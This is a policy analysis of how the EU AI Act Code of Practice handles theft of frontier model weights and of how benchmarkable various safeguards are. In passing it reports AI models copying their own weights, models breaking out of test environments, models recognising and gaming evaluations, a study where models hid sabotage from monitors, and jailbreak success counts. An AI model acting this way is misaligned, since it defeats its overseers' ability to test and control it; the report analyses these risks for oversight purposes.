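Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use its commitments to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can check them against those commitments. However, Samwald and colleagues warn that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that do not sign may use other methods but have to show that those methods are adequate.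 According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission judges these alternatives.

### What signatories have to do

Commitment 6 covers model theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised releases. A signatory begins by writing a Security Goal, which names the attackers its measures are intended to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory has to take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

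The Code's glossary defines a non-state external threat almost exactly as RAND describes the criminal syndicates in OC3. Both specify ten professionals and a budget of one million, though the Code gives the budget in euros. Since the security goal must also cover insiders, every signatory has to plan for the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop.

The Code's broad definition of insiders covers disgruntled employees, senior researchers, senior managers, AI models that try to copy their own weights, accidental leaks, and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. RAND's scoring rule calls for defences against planted job applicants only at SL4, so the Code may go beyond SL3 on this point.

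The chapter leaves open whether "other expected threat actors" include states. If the phrase means attackers who are likely to try, a frontier developer would have trouble excluding states, especially if it has publicly warned about state hackers. If the phrase means only the attackers the company has decided to plan for, it adds very little.

The signatory then puts measures in place to meet its goal. These must include the measures in Appendix 4, which has 25 objectives in five groups.

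| Group | Objectives | Examples of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor login, zero trust, regular software updates |
| Protection of the weights | 6 | A register of every device that stores them; encryption with at least 256-bit security; confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Interfaces to the weights | 4 | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; limits on output rates |
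| Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, staff training, sealed environments for running models |
| Assurance | 7 | Red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, integrity tests of staff, intrusion detection |

Each objective comes with at least one measure, which a signatory may replace with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix calls for encryption keys to be stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip built into many computers. A company could instead propose a separate hardware device that guards the keys equally well. It would have to justify the choice in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

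This is stricter than ISO/IEC 27001, under which a company's management can accept the risk of an attack and do nothing more about it. But the Code gives signatories some of the same freedom elsewhere. The purpose of Commitment 6 is to keep the risk from theft "acceptable", and signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, subject to some general rules.

The appendix also contains few numbers. It calls for regular updates, limits on output, and fewer people with direct access, but sets no deadline, rate, or maximum. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives figures for updates and direct access. An inspector could easily find that a company has no register of its weight copies, but would have to judge whether 300 people with access are too many.

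The appendix does not list two-person approval, but a signatory may still need it, because the listed measures are a minimum and its measures as a whole have to meet the Security Goal. That goal covers insiders, so a company could hardly claim to have met it if one bribed engineer could copy the weights alone. The AI Office would have to make that argument, though, because the appendix does not settle the question.

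Outside checks are the weakest part of the Code's approach to weight security. The appendix calls for independent external security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company itself makes the first judgment about that. Red-teaming must be frequent "as appropriate", and in-house staff may do it.

#### How the state of the art comes in

Commitment 6 requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The chapter refers to the state of the art elsewhere. Signatories must have a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage risks. According to one of the chapter's opening recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

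The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This wording usefully raises the requirement as defences improve, but nobody can look up what the requirement currently is. Read literally, the definition would include measures from SL4 and SL5 that no developer is known to have fully in place. The AI Office is unlikely to insist on this, because the Code also requires measures to be proportionate to the risk and lets signatories introduce them in stages as their models become more capable.

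#### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Google's framework allows a similar exception.

If open models continue to lag the frontier by four to six months, as the NCSC estimates, many models will become exempt from the Code's security requirements within a year of release. The chapter doesn't explain how to compare a model that is better at biology with one that is better at programming, so a company could claim the exemption for a model that is still the best at something dangerous. The Act has no matching exemption, so a company that stops protecting a model would still have to argue that leaving it unprotected is adequate under the Act.

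### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published a third draft of the whole Code on 11 March 2025, when about 1,000 stakeholders were taking part in the process (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The draft used RAND's security levels by name (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The table compares the draft's security commitment with the final one.

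| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Unreleased weights and "associated assets", such as algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| How well | "state-of-the-art security mitigations" | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |
| Against whom | "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries", including human and AI insiders | The attackers in the company's own goal, which must include outside non-state attackers and insiders |
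| RAND's levels | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | None |
| Stronger attackers | "higher security goals (e.g. RAND SL4 or SL5)", as the detailed measures specify | "other expected threat actors" |
| Weaker models | No exemption in the commitment | Exempt if a better model is free to download |
| ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, SP 800-53 | Not in the commitment | Not in the commitment or Appendix 4 |

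The final text moves the reference to RAND's report from the security requirement to the rules for Model Reports. Signatories must describe how their measures meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance "(such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report)". A company must therefore compare its measures with an outside benchmark, but it may choose which one, and a poor match isn't a breach in itself.

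The draft required providers to meet the SL3 "goal" or an equivalent, but did not require them to adopt RAND's list of measures. The final text covers the same attackers, so a provider that had planned for SL3 under the draft would have little reason to change its plans.

The final commitment drops the explicit step up to SL4 and SL5. Under the draft, a provider of a very dangerous model could have expected the AI Office to ask about those levels by name. Now the AI Office would first have to show that the provider should expect an attack by a state. The commitment also no longer covers training code and algorithmic insights, so it largely does not address the theft of methods rather than weights.

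Each company now words its own Security Goal, so outsiders have also lost a shared scale for comparing companies' security. By contrast, METR's sample company framework, which follows the draft Code, includes a commitment to security that meets at least SL3. GovAI found the same problem with biological risk, where companies' methods and reporting formats differ so much that their evaluations are hard to compare.

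The drafts give no reason for removing the level. Industry had complained about the third draft in general. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions inflexible and beyond what the Act requires. This is consistent with industry pressure against a fixed level but doesn't prove it. There were also reasonable grounds for the change, because keeping SL3 would have made European law depend on a document that a private American organisation can revise at any time. Copying the definition of the attacker into the glossary avoids this.

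### Who signed

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers weight security, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The chapter thus covers most of the leading Western developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations elsewhere.

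Signing the Code can commit a company to more than its own policy does. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, while the Code's definition expressly includes senior researchers. This difference need not be a violation. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a broader goal than the one it publishes, or it may be relying on the permission to introduce measures in stages. But Anthropic's August 2026 admission about such insiders would give the AI Office good reason to ask.

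### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

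The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of its new investigatory powers (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

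One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that it focused partly on how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Weight theft falls within that description. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some news reports apply the figure of 30 to the security questions, which probably overstates how many companies received them.

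The Commission did not at first name the companies it had asked for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Break-ins by their models during tests prompted the inquiry more than fear of weight theft did, but a model that can leave its test environment might also be able to copy its own weights out.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. Arab48 notes that a request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and etailment reports that it is building its own secure test environments for this purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September.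 Such tests measure what a model can do, so they give the Commission no direct evidence of how hard the model's weights would be to steal.

The AI Office has also begun to interpret the Code in meetings with signatories. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that in July 2026 the Office told signatories they may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a company accept a risk because other companies' models already create it, and Google's exception works in a similar way. But the Code's exemption for models weaker than a freely downloadable one uses the same reasoning, so the AI Office can't reject the argument entirely.

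In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide to Commitment 8 of the same chapter, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. It analyses the legal wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. The Commission does not seem to have published a comparable guide to Commitment 6. Such a guide could specify how many people may have access to the weights, or how many years it should take to steal them under the output limit, without any change to the Code.

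#### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that providers' duties, including cybersecurity, may therefore not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. The weights of such models may be the ones most worth stealing.

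Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Code's signatories do promise security "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. This clearly covers a model being prepared for customers, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the company never intends to sell. The SL5 Task Force expects the most valuable models to be used mainly inside the companies that make them. If the Commission tried to fine a company over the theft of such a model, the company's lawyers would probably first argue that the lifecycle definition does not cover it.

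### What turns a benchmark into an enforced rule

RAND studied the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors for lessons on enforcement. The American rules in these sectors show how much it matters who decides which attackers to defend against and who tests the defences.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", the attackers that a nuclear power plant has to withstand, and publishes only an outline of it so that real attackers can't plan around the details. Each plant needs an approved security plan. At least every three years, a trained team also carries out a mock assault while inspectors watch, so a plant with an approved plan can still fail.

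Under a programme that began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security sorted high-risk chemical plants into four tiers and set 18 performance standards. The plants had more freedom because each wrote its own plan for meeting the standards, which the department approved and checked through inspections. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so the department could no longer inspect the plants or enforce the standards.

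In health care, the security rule for patient data divides its measures into "required" and "addressable". An organisation may replace an addressable measure, such as encryption, if it documents why and adopts a reasonable alternative. The Department of Health and Human Services mostly investigates after a complaint or a reported breach. In 2024 its inspector general found that the department's audits had covered only 8 of 180 requirements, none of them about physical or technical safeguards.

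The Code sets a minimum attacker that companies must defend against, as the nuclear rules do, and makes companies write their own security plans, as the chemical rules did. It lets them substitute other security measures, much as the health care rules do for addressable measures. Unlike the nuclear and chemical regulators, the AI Office does not have to approve a security plan before a company goes ahead. It also has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator's mock assaults, because its power to evaluate models does not clearly extend to attacking a company's network.

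The AI Office can still judge signatories' weight security fairly well with its existing powers. It receives each signatory's unredacted framework, and Model Reports must include any available reports from outside security reviews. It could also ask every signatory for the results of the same exfiltration test, which would be easier to compare than descriptions of measures. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft, within five days, so the AI Office should learn of thefts that companies notice.

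US state laws rely more on disclosure than the EU Code does. Under California's SB 53, a developer's published framework has to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify a security level or which attackers the developer must be able to stop. Huxiu reports that Illinois's AI safety law covers development as well as release, and that state legislation also provides for yearly third-party audits. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company that makes vague commitments about weights will pass easily. California also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft that has caused neither may therefore have to report it to EU authorities within days but not to California.

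## Whether weight protection is the easiest safeguard to benchmark

A regulator with a small staff has to choose which of a developer's safeguards to check first. One argument for starting with the weights is that protection against theft is easier to benchmark than any other safeguard against catastrophic harm. More precisely, the claim is that two competent outsiders are more likely to reach the same verdict, and the correct one, when they assess how well a developer protects its weights than when they assess any other safeguard.

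Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong about whether a safeguard works. Two assessors may agree that a company requires two-person approval for copying its weights, and both wrongly believe that this would stop a thief. This matters because a process benchmark checks whether a developer has taken certain measures, such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3, while an outcome benchmark checks whether the safeguard holds when somebody tries to defeat it. One outcome benchmark for weights is a staged attempt to smuggle out a harmless file as large as the weights.

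### What a benchmark needs

Whether a safeguard is easy to benchmark depends on six things:

- a definable object, so that people can say exactly what the safeguard protects or prevents
- an agreed list of threats
- a control catalogue that developers can work from and assessors can check against
- independent assessors with enough skill and access
- a repeatable test of outcomes
- stability, so that a result is still valid by the time somebody acts on it.

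A process benchmark depends mostly on the threat list and the catalogue, while an outcome benchmark needs a repeatable test but no catalogue.

Besides weight protection, there are three main candidates for the easiest safeguard to benchmark. Misuse filters and refusals stop customers from getting dangerous help. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if someone misused it. Monitoring checks for signs that a model itself is misbehaving.

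### Misuse filters and refusals

In July 2026, researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI measured how often people could get past the safeguards of the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. They also collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

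The team then ran all 1,500 attacks on each model in three rounds. An attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least three quarters of all 72. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it passed all three rounds.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
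|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The team also measured its grading errors by having human testers label 600 of the answers that three automated graders had scored. The graders agreed with the humans on 89 percent of these answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the reported number. When two humans labelled the same answer, their agreement score was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. RAND's security levels have no comparable error rates.

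Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, at 95 percent confidence up to 0.3 percent of all combinations could still work, which is about 300,000 out of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which work better against strong safeguards but take more resources. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, so they measured how often a model complied, not how much harm its help could do.

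The team uses the results to define a "Minimal Standard" that works much like RAND's levels. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks safeguards other companies already use. The main difference from weight security is that an outsider with an ordinary customer account can show that a model fails, without the company's cooperation.

These results go out of date quickly, however. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the number of expert-chosen biological jailbreaks fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. A leaderboard that still showed the older model would have overstated the number of biological jailbreaks and understated the number in any area where it rose.

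### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Developers use evaluations to determine which safeguards a model needs. An evaluation does not prevent harm by itself, so benchmarking it means measuring how often its results are correct.

The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests produce a count of successful runs, and another team with the same simulated networks could repeat the tests. But models solved the institute's hardened network sooner than it had predicted, and once every new model can solve it, the test will no longer show differences between them. A company's rules on who may copy its weights do not become less useful as a benchmark in this way.

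Low scores are also hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may have recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Weight files cannot recognise or exploit a test, although a company's staff can temporarily improve security before an inspection.

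Nobody can directly test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and have to argue that success on these predicts success at the real task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a common weakness of current tests, along with poor questions and the risk that models have seen the test material in training.

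### Monitoring a model's own behaviour

A developer can use software or another AI model to monitor a model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flag when it seems to be working against its instructions. SHADE-Arena, a test that Kutasov, Sun and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well this works by giving a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must hide, while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour.

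The best model completed both tasks without being caught in 27 percent of attempts. The best monitor scored 0.87 on a standard measure of detection, meaning it would rate a record of sabotage as more suspicious than a record of honest work 87 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Unlike most security assessments, the experiment is repeatable and yields an outcome. Its weakness is that the testers told the models to misbehave. A model that developed its own reasons for sabotage might go about it differently, and there is no agreed list of the ways it could do so. Sabotage is also hard to define. Copying a file without permission is easy to recognise, but an agent that deletes a log may be hiding something or following a badly worded instruction.

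### How the four compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| | Weight protection | Misuse filters and refusals | Capability evaluations | Behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definable object | Strong: files | Medium: some requests also have legitimate uses | Medium: testers must turn "dangerous" into specific tasks | Weak: misbehaviour depends on context |
| Agreed threats | Strong: 38 attack vectors, five kinds of attacker | Medium: many known techniques, but new ones keep appearing | Medium: companies fear similar abilities but set different thresholds | Weak |
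| Control catalogue | Strong | Medium: published advice, no standard list | Weak | Weak |
| Independent assessors | Medium | Strong: anyone with an account can test | Medium: a few specialised organisations | Weak: outsiders rarely have enough access |
| Repeatable outcome test | Weak | Strong | Medium: low scores are ambiguous | Medium: only staged misbehaviour |
| Stability | Medium: basic controls last, deadlines age | Weak: each new model needs a new test | Weak: models outgrow tests | Weak |

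Weight protection is easiest to benchmark on the object protected, the threats to it and the catalogue of controls. The catalogue was usable before the control lists of 2026, because Barrett and colleagues could point developers to a mapping between RAND's security levels and NIST's documents.

Weight protection's rating for independent assessors is lower than the number of professional auditors would suggest. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months and largely accept what the company tells them. At the next level, they spend months gathering their own evidence and can find basic failures of security controls. Only the two highest levels could uncover deliberate deception by the company, and neither is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call great uncertainty,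 that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and that costs start at about $1 million at the next.

Security experts also seem to think much of the work remains to be done. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants rated what the field should do next. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance. Specifications for top-tier security red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness, and security standards seventh. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, so they would benefit from more demand for both. Even so, people in the field would hardly rank such protocols so high if they thought the existing ones were good enough.

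### The closest comparison: algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights, RAND's term for the know-how behind a model, make a useful comparison because RAND tried to benchmark their protection with the same method it used for weights. The same company holds both, and the same spies want both. In the July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts through a workshop, written contributions and follow-up interviews. They kept the nine groups of attacks used for weights and listed 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to insights, including reading a colleague's screen, drawing information out of someone in conversation, and learning secrets from former employees.

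The five levels for insights match the same five categories of attacker. They build on the levels for weights, because a thief can learn some of a developer's methods from the weights. Most of the added protection comes from dividing knowledge between groups of staff:

- At level 1, ordinary security covers nearly everything.
- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it.
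- At level 3, the company defines formal compartments and keeps a list of who may enter each.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and employees face strict rules on travel and social media.
- At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

Insights therefore have a list of attacks, a set of attackers and graded security levels, just as weights do. They are still much harder to benchmark because an inspector cannot say where they are. A single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief could steal each in a different way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decided against matching controls to types of insight for this reason. At SL2, RAND could require that weights stay on servers and off laptops, which removes a whole class of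 attacks and gives an inspector something to check. No such rule is practical for ideas that researchers discuss every day.

Limits on outgoing data also work for weights because the files are huge, but a few lines describing a new training method would get out in seconds. The experts rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees as feasible routes to insights for every category of attacker, including amateurs.

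Theft of insights is also harder to recognise afterwards than theft of weights. If a rival starts using a developer's secret technique, it may have stolen it or discovered it independently, and the developer may never find out which. A rival that runs an identical copy of the weights could not have produced them independently.

The experts agreed on the two lowest security levels for insights but disagreed about the higher ones. Some with a background in commercial cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential. The pattern for weights is similar. Weights are easier to benchmark mainly because they are files that a company can count and gather in one place, not because RAND's method works better for them.

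### The best case for the claim

Supporters of the claim that weight protection is the easiest safeguard to benchmark can point to unusual agreement about it. Brundage and colleagues compare how company policies, state laws in California and New York, and the EU Code cover four kinds of risk from AI. Information security, which includes theft of weights, is the only kind that all of these cover fully. Company policies and the state laws cover deliberate misuse only in part.

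A process benchmark for weights also uses existing skills. An auditor who has checked access rights at a bank can check them at an AI company, and many of the questions have plain answers, such as whether the company has a register of every copy of its weights. By contrast, assessing misuse filters requires people who understand both the model and the dangerous subject, and such people disagree. When specialists reviewed the technical requests for the FAR.AI tests, their ratings diverged for chemistry and explosives, where a request can have a legitimate industrial or educational use.

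The basic controls also change slowly. A rule that no one may copy the weights without another person's involvement applies to this year's model and the next one, whereas jailbreak counts go out of date with each new release. This is a considerable advantage for a regulator that needs several years to write a rule. The advantage is smaller for detailed controls such as deadlines for software updates, which AI-assisted hacking has already made obsolete.

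Supporters need only claim that process benchmarks are useful, not that they prove security. For example, a company that keeps its weights on laptops fails such a benchmark without further testing.

### The best case against it

Opponents answer that the agreement is about the measures, and nobody has shown how well they work. FAR.AI's team could attack a filter thousands of times and count the failures, and its first round alone produced 60,000 answers per model. But thieves rarely disclose that they have stolen weights, so the public record contains almost no failures to count.

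Staged thefts could fill the gap, but they are slow. If skilled testers would succeed in 20 percent of attempts at one company and 40 percent at another, they would need about 80 attempts at each to tell the two apart reliably. At one month per attempt, a single team would need more than six years for each company, and both companies would have changed their systems long before the testing ended.

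The lack of a count also makes weight protection harder to improve. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest filters to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, but a security team may go for years without learning which of its controls a real spy would have defeated.

Security levels exist, but not every developer measures itself against them. Stelling and colleagues describe one company's framework, which takes its security measures from RAND's 2024 report. The company promises to make theft "extremely difficult" for criminals and eventually for states. But the framework scored 0 percent on whether its thresholds for protecting the weights were quantitative, so there is no number that anyone can check. The company also scored only 13 percent for its safeguards against misuse, so the problem is not limited to weights.

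The opponents' counts for filters measure outcomes only in a narrow sense, because they record whether a model answered a request in a test, not whether anybody caused harm with the answer. Even so, a jailbreak that works in the test also works on the real product, whereas a document that describes an access control does not show that the control works.

Current evidence suggests that weight protection is the easiest safeguard to benchmark by process, while misuse filters are the easiest to benchmark by outcome. The precise claim that weight protection is the easiest safeguard to benchmark fails because it requires the verdict to be correct as well as agreed on. The claim is closest to true at SL1 and SL2, where the experts agree and most failures are easy to see.

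### Easy to measure and important to have

The ease of measuring a safeguard does not show how much harm it prevents. A developer could reach SL5 and still sell access to a model that helps any customer plan an attack. Suppose RAND's amateur attacker, who has $1,000, wants such help. A company at SL1 could probably stop this attacker from stealing its weights, but finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 with FAR.AI's tools. A jailbreak would cost more without those tools, though it would probably still be easier than stealing the weights.

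A state or a well-funded gang may have different priorities, since a stolen copy runs without the filters on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may build a well-protected service for its customers while leaving the storage of its weights exposed. An auditor who examined only the public service would badly underestimate the risk. The two safeguards guard against different people, so a good score for one is weak evidence about the other.

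The same paper warns that auditors easily end up checking what is easiest to assess instead of what matters most for risk. In financial auditing, for example, US inspectors still complained years after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s that auditors worked through procedures and risked missing larger problems. If a regulator graded developers mainly on weight security, companies would have a reason to move staff and money to it from ungraded safeguards.

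Something like this has already happened, though it has not favoured weight security. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of AI companies focus more on what models can do than on companies' practices and protective measures. Most outside evaluators have no more access than ordinary customers, so they test what a customer can reach. More work on weight security would at first correct this imbalance, and would create a new one only if it replaced the other tests. A regulator can reduce that risk by setting a minimum for each safeguard, so that a company cannot offset a weak filter with strong weight security.

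### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would test whether process scores predict outcomes. Assessors would score several developers against RAND's SL3 controls. Red teams who did not know the scores would then attack each company with the same budget, time and starting access. If the companies with higher scores resisted the attacks more often, the control list would be a good substitute for testing. If the scores did not predict which companies resisted, the supporters would have shown only that compliance is easy to check. There are few frontier developers, so the assessors would probably have to score separate sites or networks within each company to get enough cases.

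Two teams of auditors could also assess the same developer independently. Comparing their level of agreement with the 0.80 among FAR.AI's human labellers would show whether weight protection yields more consistent verdicts than filters do. The auditors should judge whether the developer could stop a crime syndicate as well as whether each control exists, because a regulator needs the first judgement, which is harder to make.

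Filters need a similar check. Developers know how many accounts they have closed for dangerous use and could compare these numbers with the jailbreak counts for their models, adjusting for how many people use each model and how closely the company monitors them. If models with no known jailbreaks were misused just as much, the counts would be a poor guide to harm, and the opponents' best example would be much weaker.

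Cheaper attack testing could change the comparison fastest. With AI agents as testers, a developer could commission the 80 attempts on its own network within weeks. The runs would cover only digital attacks and would not be fully independent of each other, but they would give weight protection a repeatable outcome test, which is where it now compares worst with other safeguards.
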